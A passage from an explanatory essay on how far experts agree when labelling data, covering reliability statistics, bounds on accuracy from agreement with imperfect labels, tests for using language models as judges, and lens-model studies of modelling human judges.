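α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. In the example, 40 of the 200 verdicts are positive, so it is 2 × 40 × 160 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.322. The observed disagreement is 0.20, so alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing verdicts, and on a numerical scale it can weight large gaps more heavily than small ones.

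Because alpha pools the verdicts, it is lower when one rater is stricter than the others. If one expert gives every essay a 4 and another gives every essay a 2, kappa is 0, because experts with those scoring habits would never agree by chance either. But alpha is close to −1, because two scores drawn at random from the pool would match about half the time, while the experts' actual scores never match. A negative alpha therefore does not necessarily mean that experts rank the cases in opposite orders.

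For numerical ratings, researchers often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the cases rather than from noise or differences between raters. By one common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Klaus Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67. These thresholds are conventions, and none of these statistics measures how often the experts are right.

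### How far experts agree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language-model responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they went through the rating scales, practised on other examples and discussed their differences. Working separately, each then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential for harm.

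Agreement was poor on all eight. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a response conveyed the limits of an AI system, to 0.295, for active listening. With all the ratings pooled it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled figure to 0.525, which is fair under the guideline. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about responses to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

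Agreement varied more in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which tests how language models treat their users in simulated conversations. For four of its criteria, panels of four or five outside experts each judged the same nine conversations as pass, borderline or fail. Alpha was 0.121 for whether the model supported a learner's own reasoning and about 0.5 for the other three criteria, the highest being 0.538, for whether it suggested breaks or limits. Nine conversations are too few for precise estimates, and the researchers calculated no margins of error. Another 126 items had only one reviewer each, so expert agreement on them is unknown.

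The lowest ICC comes from a study in which the experts gave similar scores. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 21 AI-written plans for finding out which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The experts did not know which system had written each plan. Their scores for overall quality differed by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, yet the ICC was −0.15.

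Yao and colleagues explain that this can happen in a small sample when the differences between cases are small compared with the raters' disagreement. Suppose that one expert scores two plans 5 and 6 and the other scores them 6 and 5. The experts differ by only one point on each plan, but both plans average 5.5, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. Such ratings may show that all the plans are decent but still be useless for ranking them. Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether their own company's package of research instructions improved the plans. It appeared to add 0.39 points, less than the typical gap between the two experts on a single plan.

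### Carelessness, unclear instructions and different standards

You can't tell from a low coefficient why experts disagree, and the remedy depends on the reason. A careless expert makes random errors, which more raters or a second look will reduce. Researchers can measure these errors by giving experts some of the same cases again later without telling them. Jafari and colleagues could not do this because they collected only one rating per psychiatrist for each response and quality.

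In Jafari and colleagues' most striking result, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for making the limits of AI clear. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Alpha was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues describe this value as some raters scoring high where others scored low, but carelessness is a poor explanation for it, since a steady difference in strictness is enough to produce it, as with the essays.

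In an interview, the strict psychiatrist said they gave a high score only if a response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both could state the standard they applied, and averaging their scores gives many responses a 3, which matches neither standard.

Jafari and colleagues go further and claim that each psychiatrist had a coherent outlook across all eight qualities. The evidence for this is weaker. They describe 5 as the best score on every quality, but elsewhere they treat high harm scores as meaning more harm, so it is unclear whether the strict psychiatrist was the one of the psychiatrists who found the responses most harmful or least harmful.

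Some of the disagreement on ImpactBench comes from unclear criteria. Reviewers asked whether step-by-step instructions count as support for a learner's reasoning, and whether "real-world" social connection includes talking to other people online. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues can answer such questions in the next version of the criteria and see whether agreement rises. Reviewers also questioned whether it is always harmful for someone to feel close to an AI. The criteria can specify an answer to that question too, but this would not show that the answer is right.

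The same is true of the psychiatrists. If the instructions had reserved scores of 4 and 5 for responses in which the AI identifies itself as an AI, all three psychiatrists could have followed that rule, and their agreement would probably have risen sharply. But whoever wrote the rule would have settled the dispute in favour of the strict psychiatrist before anyone rated a response. Writing such a rule is a way of explicating "making the limits of AI clear", so the rule needs to be defended like any other explication. High agreement would show that people can apply the rule, but people can also agree when they apply a bad rule.

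Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have settled the psychiatrists' differences, because the calibration session had already failed to bring them together and because one of them would have had to give up a defensible clinical view. They add that discussion can only reveal a correct answer if there is one, and quote a psychiatrist's remark that "there's no blood test for a good response". The calibration argument is the weakest, since the session lasted only 90 minutes and they concede that better calibration might have helped. The other two are persuasive about the limits of AI, where the psychiatrists' standards conflict openly, but less so about qualities such as correctness, where some of the disagreement may come from mistakes. The panel also had just three members, all trained in the United States, so Jafari and colleagues claim only to have found one carefully prepared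 case in which experts failed to agree.

### Oracles, sensors and constructed truth

Doctors disagree with one another and with their own earlier assessments. For this reason, Högberg and colleagues reject the view of an expert as an oracle, whose answers would need no second opinion, or as a sensor, which would give a neutral reading like a thermometer's.

This is a good argument against treating experts as oracles or perfect sensors, but it is less effective against the more modest view that they are imperfect sensors. Thermometers also give varying readings, so engineers calibrate them and average the results. Dawid and Skene's method treats experts in much the same way. However, the modest view requires a fact for the experts to detect. Whether a patient has a tumour is such a fact, and a tissue sample can confirm it. It is much harder to say what fact the two psychiatrists were trying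 to detect when one required an explicit reminder and the other did not.

Högberg and colleagues argue more broadly that people construct every ground truth, even one based on instruments. Their example is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. Its compilers counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the spot without the crater and a later image with it. Different images or a different definition would have produced different labels, so the labels depend on human choices. But Högberg and colleagues say the catalogue probably labels some fresh craters as not fresh. If so, those labels are wrong about the craters' age, whatever choices produced them. A reference standard that people construct is therefore not necessarily arbitrary, and it can still contain errors.

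### Keeping the spread of verdicts

Some researchers want developers to train and test systems on the full spread of verdicts instead of reducing them to one label. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote would then count as different results, and a system could learn that some cases are disputed. Jafari and colleagues recommend sending disputed cases to a person. They also suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they start, so that users of the data can see which ratings came from which approach. They consider averaging a policy choice because it determines which errors a system will make and who will bear the risk.

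They would still allow ordinary averaging for qualities on which experts agree well enough, but none of their own eight qualities would meet the thresholds they use.

Keeping the spread of verdicts has more drawbacks than it may seem to. A 3–2 vote is a very rough estimate of opinion in a profession, since it is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of all such experts siding with the majority. A precise estimate takes many more verdicts per case, and experts are expensive. The spread also preserves careless mistakes along with considered dissent, unless somebody has told them apart. Scoring is also harder, because there is no longer one right answer to match.

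Somebody also has to decide what the system will do when experts disagree, because a chatbot has to send a person in distress a single reply. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers, but they acknowledge that this won't work for a general-purpose chatbot, which may not know whether its next user is curious or in danger.

Keeping the verdicts that developers already have adds little to these costs, which mostly come from collecting more verdicts and using them. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several reference standards for the same problem and comparing the results, which is easy if developers kept the original verdicts and may be impossible otherwise. Whoever prepared the mushroom data could have kept the field guide's third category with almost no extra work, and anyone who needed only two could have merged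 categories later.

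## What a score of agreement with experts shows

Suppose developers merge the experts' verdicts into one label per case, and a system matches 90% of the labels in the test set. The system may be right more or less often than that, because some of the labels may be wrong.

Some of the uncertainty is statistical, because a test set is a sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions that together justify treating the score as an estimate for new cases. The test cases must be independent of the system, drawn independently from the same population as the new cases, and sufficient in number. A system that matches 90 labels out of 100 could plausibly have a long-run agreement rate between about 83% and 94%. More cases would narrow this range but wouldn't correct for wrong labels, because the long-run rate would still measure agreement with the same kind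 of labels.

### From agreement to accuracy

Take cases that have a true yes-or-no answer, such as whether a tumour is malignant. Let q be the share of labels that are right, and let a be the share of cases on which the system agrees with the label. Let x be the share on which the system and the label are both wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong verdicts on the same case must match, so x is part of the agreement. The cases then fall into four groups:

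| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | a − x | 1 − q − x |
| **System wrong** | q − a + x | x |

The system's accuracy is the sum of the top row:

accuracy = 1 + a − q − 2x

None of the four shares can be negative, so x is at least 0 and at least a − q, and it is at most a and at most 1 − q. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of x into the formula gives

|a + q − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − q|

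where the vertical bars mean the size of a number regardless of its sign.

If 90% of the labels are correct (q = 0.9) and the system agrees with 90% of them (a = 0.9), the system's accuracy can be anything from 80% to 100%. On 1,000 scans, 100 labels are wrong and the system disagrees with 100 labels. If these are the same 100 scans, the system is right about all 1,000. If they are 100 different scans, the system is wrong about 200, because it repeats 100 wrong labels and disagrees with 100 correct ones.

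When q is 0.9, a perfect system would score 0.90, because it would agree with the labels only where they are right. A system that copied every label, mistakes included, would score 1.00 but be right only 90% of the time. Anyone who chose the system with the higher score would choose the less accurate one. A system that scores above q must make some errors, because it must have matched some wrong labels. A system that scores 0.97 has an accuracy between 87% and 93%, so developers who raise a system's score from 0.90 to 0.97 may have made it less accurate.

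Developers rarely know q. They could estimate it by checking some labels against tissue samples, but then they could check the system against the same samples and would need the labels less.

### Whether the errors coincide

The range is wide because a and q do not determine x, the share of cases on which the system and the labels make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, the formula for two raters from the previous section applies, and with q = 0.9 it becomes

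a = 0.1 + 0.8 × accuracy

A score of 0.90 then means that the system is perfect, and a score of 0.82 means that it is right 90% of the time. A higher score always means a more accurate system, and no system can be expected to score above 0.90. A theorem in *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) covers more cases. A system's excess error is how much more often it errs than the best possible system would. Under certain conditions on the label errors, the excess error in predicting the truth is at most a fixed multiple of the excess error in predicting the labels. In the example the multiple is 1.25, since a score 8 points below the maximum corresponds to an accuracy 10 points below it.

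Independence is plausible if the wrong labels come from tired radiologists clicking the wrong button, but much less plausible if the radiologists all overlook tumours in the same hard-to-see spot behind the heart. A system trained on their labels can learn to overlook those tumours too, and its mistakes will then count as correct because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

Statisticians who study medical tests have a weaker assumption for such cases. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) defines a "tendency to wrongly agree" with the reference test, which a new test has if the new test is wrong on at least half of the cases that the reference test gets wrong. If that holds for both malignant and healthy scans in the example, x is at least 0.05. The system's accuracy is then between 80% and 90%, which rules out a perfect system.

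Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but a system that copied every expert judgement, including any mistaken ones, would still have a kappa of 1. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes kappa between an automated grader and a human reference as a measure of the grader's consistency with that reference, not its absolute correctness.

### Noisy marks and correlation

For numerical ratings, developers often report a correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Random error in either set tends to lower it, an effect that psychologists call attenuation. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula

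observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a set of scores that does not come from random error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose one examiner's essay marks have a reliability of 0.64. A program always gives the same essay the same mark, so its reliability is 1, and its marks correlate with the examiner's at 0.60. The true correlation is 0.60 ÷ √0.64 = 0.75. If the developers replaced the examiner's marks with the average marks of three equally reliable examiners, reliability would rise to about 0.84, and the observed correlation would rise to 0.75 × √0.84, or about 0.69, without any change to the program.

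The term "true correlation" is misleading. The correction removes only random error, and it assumes that the random errors in the two sets of marks are unrelated. If all the examiners favour long essays, that preference affects every set of marks in the same way and counts as reliable variation. The figure of 0.75 therefore estimates how closely the program follows whatever the examiners have in common, including any such preference. The correction is also sensitive to the estimate of reliability. If the developers had put the examiner's reliability at 0.30, the corrected correlation would have been 1.10, above the maximum possible value of 1.

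### Experts as a yardstick

Since labels contain errors, developers often compare a system's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. This is more informative than the system's score alone, but a system can meaningfully score higher than the experts' figure, which people sometimes treat as the maximum. For example, two examiners whose marks each have a reliability of 0.64 will correlate with each other at no more than 0.64, while a program without random error could correlate with either of them at up to 0.80.

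The same thing happens with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose three radiologists each judge 80% of scans correctly and make their errors independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of scans, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. The majority verdict is right on about 90%.

| | True accuracy | Agreement with one other panel member | Agreement with the panel's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
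| A member of the panel | 80% | 68% | 84% |
| A fourth radiologist, equally good | 80% | 68% | 74% |
| A perfect system | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| A copy of the majority vote | 90% | 84% | 100% |

The perfect system agrees with a radiologist more often than another radiologist does. But a system that copies the panel's majority vote scores higher than the perfect system in both agreement columns, because it repeats some of the panel's mistakes.

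The table also shows that comparing a score against a consensus with a score against individuals can easily mislead. Suppose developers report that their system agrees with the consensus on 74% of scans, whereas doctors agree with each other on 68%. The system appears to be better than the doctors, but it may be exactly as good as a fourth radiologist. Panel members also have an advantage when scored against the consensus, because each one's vote helps decide the majority. A fair comparison scores the system and an expert against the same target, with that expert's vote left out.

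Matching the rate at which experts agree with each other does not prove that a system is good either. A system that agrees with a radiologist on 68% of scans, when the radiologist is right on 80%, could have an accuracy of anything from 48% to 88%. Readers often can't make even this weak comparison. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban selected to cover the main kinds of failure, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters.

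### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether researchers may use a language model instead of human annotators, the people who supply labels. The test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases.

The researchers exclude one annotator. For each case, they work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the language model, and what share gave the same label as the excluded annotator. For numerical ratings, they compare distances instead. They then calculate how often the model was closer to the remaining annotators and how often the excluded annotator was, counting ties for both.

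Suppose one radiologist is set aside and compared with the model on 100 scans to see which is closer to the other two radiologists. The model is closer on 12 scans, the radiologist is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the model scores 0.82 and the radiologist scores 0.88. Before comparing the scores, the researchers subtract an allowance, ε, from the radiologist's score because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for casual online workers. With ε = 0.2, the model only has to beat 0.68.

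The researchers then use a t-test to check whether the model's lead over the reduced figure is too large to put down to chance. They repeat the procedure with each annotator set aside in turn and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

In the example, the model would win against this radiologist, although the radiologist was closer to the others more often than the model was. With ε = 0.1, the model would not win. The results also depended on ε in Calderon and colleagues' own data. Nearly every model passed on nearly every data set when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. They say that researchers have to justify the value they choose. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given a particular view of what an expert's time is worth.

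Calderon and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, on ten data sets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within a data set. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed for colour features, but the models struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border.

A model can pass the test merely because it usually gives the mark that experts give most often. Three experts rated summaries of articles, and for factual consistency they gave the top mark of 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral, a small model, also gave mostly 5s, whereas the other models gave 5s only about 30% of the time. Mistral was the only one of the six models to do well on factual consistency, although its scores on the whole data set had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts'. A program that printed "5" every time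 would probably have passed too. Calderon and colleagues treat the result partly as a success, because the test detected that Mistral's marks were distributed like the experts', but they also propose giving more weight to cases with rare labels.

They argue that their test can show that a model is better than a human annotator, whereas traditional measures can only show whether it matches one. But "better" here means closer to the other annotators. They prove that the best possible judge by their measure always predicts the majority vote, or the average for numerical ratings. That judge is the perfect copier from the earlier example, and a model that noticed a tumour the whole panel had missed would score lower for it. Their test is a sensible way to decide whether a model can replace one member of a panel that researchers already trust. They recommend using experts and reporting how well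 the annotators agree, since a model may easily beat weak annotators.

A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), also works when different people have labelled different cases. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each case, replaces one with the language model's label, and compares agreement within these mixed panels to agreement within the all-human ones. The model passes if agreement is not appreciably lower in the mixed panels. About 100 cases are often enough. In experiments on real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task. The test checks whether a model preserves the signal the annotators share, including any error they all make.

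### When several ratings are defensible

Each case so far has had one true answer, but a single rater may think that more than one rating of the same case is reasonable. For instance, a sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this problem to missing context and to poorly defined concepts such as "stereotype".

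Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when researchers make raters choose one answer even when they consider more than one reasonable. Suppose that 20% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable rating of a comment, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. If the raters who would accept either split evenly, 35% of all raters will choose "toxic" and 65% "not toxic". The majority label is then "not toxic", although half of the raters consider "toxic" reasonable. The same split could also come from raters who each consider only one answer reasonable, and nobody can tell from the choices alone which is the case.

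An agreement score can distort a comparison between a language model and people when more than one rating is reasonable. The model and the human raters might treat exactly the same ratings as reasonable, but where both answers are reasonable, the model might always answer "toxic" while people usually answer "not toxic". The model's agreement score would then be low even though it differs from people only in how it breaks ties.

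Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking both the raters and the language model for every rating they consider reasonable. Whoever uses the results can then decide how to treat doubtful cases. A website might remove any comment that at least half the raters think could reasonably be called toxic, while a researcher counting clear insults might set a stricter rule. Another approach is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In simulations, one rating per case with this option was as useful for choosing a model as three ratings without it.

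On 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a model by its agreement with forced choices sometimes gave one that performed about 30% worse than the model chosen using the full sets of reasonable ratings. In the most striking example, on online comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last by forced choices, but Mistral Small was the best model when several ratings could count as reasonable.

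That example depends on an assumption about how often raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", because the comments came with forced choices only. In one version of the analysis, with five models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 led to the best decisions when Guerdan and colleagues set this share at 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when they set it at 30% or more. The example shows convincingly that relying on forced choices can lead to picking the wrong model, but finding out whether that happened here would require asking the raters whether they would also have accepted "toxic".

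### When there is no true answer

The bounds depend on q and x, which are defined in terms of the truth. Two of the psychiatrists described earlier disagreed about whether a chatbot has to identify itself as an AI to deserve a high score for making its limits clear. If no fact settles which of them was right, then q is undefined, and so is the system's accuracy. The agreement score still measures how well a system predicts a particular psychiatrist's ratings, which is useful to anyone who wants to know what she would say.

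One could restore q by defining the right answer as whatever most psychiatrists would say. The derivation would then work as before for yes-or-no verdicts, with q as the share of labels that match the profession's majority opinion. But "accuracy" would now mean agreement with the profession, so a system that scored 100% could still be no help to someone who asks whether the profession's standard is a good one.

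The bounds also fail when a case has several acceptable answers, because a system can then differ from a correct label without being wrong. Suppose every label is acceptable and a system matches 70% of them. If each case had only one true answer, the system's accuracy would be exactly 70%. If cases can have several acceptable answers, 70% is only a minimum, and the share of its answers that are acceptable could be as high as 100%.

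Pooling judges' scores raises reliability, so comparing a panel of language models with single human experts overstates the models' advantage in consistency. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluate emotional support from chatbots. They put the correlation between human raters at about 0.45 and report a figure of about 0.84 for five language models judging together. The models' individual figures were between 0.47 and 0.63. If 0.45 is the correlation between single human raters, the average of five such raters would have a reliability of about 0.80.

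On a set of real support conversations, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40, and at 0.15 on another measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their checks replace a study in which people use the same criteria. They also tested whether the models could rank chatbots built to behave well or badly, and 13 of 16 predictions were correct. That is better evidence than the models' agreement with each other, since five models that learned from much of the same text may share a mistaken idea of comfort.

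## Why a model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert

A system that learns only from an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. This is possible because the judgements contain random errors as well as knowledge, and a simple model can keep much of the knowledge while leaving out most of the random errors. Psychologists began to notice this in the 1960s. They call replacing a judge with a model of that judge "bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name.

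### Modelling a judge

Suppose an admissions tutor rates applicants from 1 to 10 after looking at each one's test score and school grades. Psychologists call such pieces of information cues. A statistician can model the tutor by linear regression, which means finding the constant and the weights w₁ and w₂ in

predicted rating = constant + w₁ × test score + w₂ × grades

that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the ones the tutor gave. "Close" here means that the squared differences add up to as little as possible. The statistician never looks at how the applicants later did at university.

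The tutor might give one applicant a 7 on Monday morning and another with the same scores a 5 on Friday afternoon. The model gives both applicants the same rating, perhaps a 6, because its rating depends only on the scores. But it also leaves out anything the tutor knows that does not fit a weighted sum. She may have learned, for instance, that high grades mean little when the test score is very low. The model is more accurate than the tutor if the errors it removes matter more than the knowledge it leaves out.

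### The lens model equation

A formula for this trade-off comes from research on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", which treats a judgement and the criterion as two separate functions of the same cues. Researchers fit one regression to the judge's ratings and another to the criterion. They need the second only to analyse the judge's accuracy, not to build the model of the judge. The formula has five terms:

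- rₐ is the judge's achievement, the correlation between her ratings and the criterion.
- Rₛ is the correlation between her ratings and the predictions of her own model. It shows how consistently she follows a fixed set of weights.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the criterion and the best linear prediction of it from the cues. It shows how predictable the criterion is.
- G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It shows how well the judge's weights match the best ones.
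- C is the correlation between the residuals, the parts of the ratings and of the criterion that the two models fail to predict. It is positive if the judge uses the cues in some valid non-linear way, or knows something that the researchers did not record.

To derive the formula, rescale the ratings and the criterion so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Each is then a prediction plus a residual. For the ratings, the prediction has a standard deviation of Rₛ and the residual one of √(1 − Rₛ²). The same holds for the criterion, with Rₑ in place of Rₛ. Residuals from a regression do not correlate with the cues, so neither model's predictions correlate with the other model's residuals. That leaves only the link between the two predictions and the link between the two residuals:

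rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The model of the judge consists of her predicted ratings without the residuals. Their covariance with the criterion is G × Rₑ × Rₛ, and dividing by their standard deviation, Rₛ, gives a correlation of G × Rₑ. The model is therefore more accurate than the judge exactly when

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) > C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from her own weights, and the right side is the accuracy she gains from knowledge the linear model misses. If C is 0 and her weights have any merit, the model is more accurate unless she follows them perfectly.

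### Twenty-nine psychologists

The best-known test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), which reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, of varying experience, on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists did not meet the patients, but rated each one on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using the patient's profile on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that produces 11 scores. The criterion was the patient's diagnosis, either psychosis or neurosis. This was a demanding test for a weighted sum because the psychologists believed that the difference between psychosis and neurosis lay in complicated patterns among the scores.

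The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model's at 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models (26 in some later accounts) were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. The advantage also held on new cases. When Goldberg built the models from half of the profiles and tested them on the other half, 86% were still more accurate than their psychologists. When he used only 86 profiles to build them, 72% were.

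He also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient and modelled the average. This time the model was slightly less accurate than the averaged ratings, at 0.33 against 0.35.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G, match with the best weights | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rₑ, predictability of the diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rₛ, consistency | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C, link between the residuals | 0.08 | 0.13 |
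| Accuracy of the model (G × Rₑ) | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy of the judgements (rₐ) | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The equation fits these figures. For the typical psychologist, it gives 0.241 + 0.046 = 0.287, slightly above the reported 0.28. A small gap is expected because the figures are rounded averages over 29 people. For the averaged ratings, it gives 0.295 + 0.052 = 0.347, which rounds to the reported 0.35.

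The table also shows why modelling improved accuracy for one psychologist but not for the average of many. Modelling removes inconsistency, but it also loses any knowledge outside the linear model. Inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.31 × 0.23 = 0.07, more than the 0.05 that the knowledge outside the model added. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so what remained lowered the accuracy of the averaged ratings by only 0.33 × 0.11 = 0.04, less than the 0.05 that the knowledge outside the model still added.

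### Three parts of an error

Averaging and modelling remove different errors. Suppose a psychologist's error in judging a patient has three independent parts. The first varies with her mood and attention that day. The second comes from a personal habit, such as trusting one of the 11 scores too much, which she repeats every time but her colleagues do not share. The third is shared by all the psychologists. Let the average squared sizes of these parts be 4, 3 and 2. These figures are invented, and they leave out the non-linear knowledge that a model loses.

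| | Error of the day | Personal habit | Shared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One psychologist | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Model of that psychologist | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of 29 psychologists | 0.14 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Model of that average | 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.10 |

Modelling one psychologist removes only the errors that vary from day to day. Averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists also removes most of the effect of their personal habits, because one may trust a score too much and another too little. This fits Goldberg's results, in which the averaged ratings were more accurate than the typical model. But he points out that averaging is expensive, because every psychologist has to judge every patient. A model takes up a psychologist's time only once, when it is built.

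### What counted as correct

Goldberg's criterion was itself a clinical judgement, because other clinicians had diagnosed the patients. A correlation of 0.31 therefore shows how well a model predicted a diagnosis. The data also included only patients those clinicians considered clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, and the result might have been different for doubtful patients.

He also marks three of the seven samples, with 300 patients in total, as "uncontaminated" and refers to an earlier monograph for the details. Psychologists usually call a criterion contaminated when the people who decide it have already seen the test scores. If that happened in the other four samples, some of the judges' apparent accuracy there came from reading the profiles in the same way as the clinicians who decided the criterion.

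The uncontaminated samples give modelling much weaker support. The typical model was more accurate than the typical psychologist in two of them (0.18 against 0.16 and 0.25 against 0.15) but less accurate in the largest (0.13 against 0.20). Weighting the three samples by their numbers of patients puts the psychologist slightly ahead, at about 0.18 against the model's 0.16. This rough calculation on small samples does not show that modelling fails when the criterion is uncontaminated, but it is a reason for caution about relying on this study alone.

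### Results from many tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task environments in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' mean achievement was 0.55, and the mean accuracy of their models was 0.64. On average, the judges' weights matched the best ones well (G was 0.81), and C was only 0.05, so the judges had little non-linear knowledge for the models to leave out. These figures come from a working paper and may differ from those in the version published in Psychological Bulletin in 2008.

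The gain of 0.09 is larger than in Goldberg's study, but it may not apply to every kind of expert. Most of the environments were laboratory tasks, and the researchers usually gave people the cues as ready-made values. Where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, C averaged 0.13 instead of 0.03, which suggests that they were using information the researchers had not recorded. Karelaia and Hogarth found that modelling helped less in such tasks, and less when the judges were more expert. After allowing for differences between the tasks, they found that experts' weights were no closer to the best weights than novices' were, but that experts followed their own weights more consistently, which leaves less inconsistency for a model to remove.

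A radiologist reading a scan has to find the cues herself, so a weighted sum of a few recorded features would probably lose much of what she knows. A neural network that uses the whole scan can capture more of it, including non-linear patterns. But a program flexible enough to learn her subtler knowledge can also learn her random errors, unless it has enough examples for the errors to cancel out.

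*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) included only tasks in which the judges got no feedback, as often happens in professional life. Across the 49 tasks, the judges' mean accuracy was 0.39 and the models' was 0.46. But in medicine the models and the judges were almost equal, at 0.41 and 0.40, and in business the models were slightly less accurate, at 0.47 against 0.50.

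Kaufmann and colleagues then corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, which raised the judges' figure to 0.45 and the models' to 0.62. They put the gain from modelling at 0.23, but they subtracted the uncorrected figure for judges from the corrected figure for models. The difference between the two corrected figures is 0.17.

Even 0.17 may be too high, because Kaufmann and colleagues probably overcorrected G for unreliable ratings. Random error in the ratings lowers a judge's own correlation with the criterion, but it has much less effect on G. The psychologist Dawes (1972) points out in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that such error shrinks all the regression weights by the same factor on average, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

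### Random and equal weights

Goldberg thought that a model of a judge is more accurate than the judge because it keeps her sound policy and leaves out her inconsistency in applying it. Dawes thought so too, until he realised he could test the idea with a model that was just as consistent but did not contain the judge's policy. He put all the cues on a common scale, arranged them so that higher values should predict higher values of the criterion, and gave each cue a weight of random size. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares the average result of 10,000 such models per task with the judges, the judges' models, and a rule that weights every cue equally.

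| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
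| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights were more accurate than the judges' own weights in three of the five tasks and less accurate in the other two. Dawes therefore overstated the case in 1972 when he wrote of his earlier explanation, "I was wrong." Later in the same paper he said only that the explanation "may" be wrong. By 1979 he described random weights as doing about as well as the judges' weights, which is a fair summary of the table and still means that the judges' particular weights added little.

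Exact weights often matter less than one might expect, because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rise and fall together. For example, suppose two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, each have a variance of 1. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, so they correlate at 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different cue.

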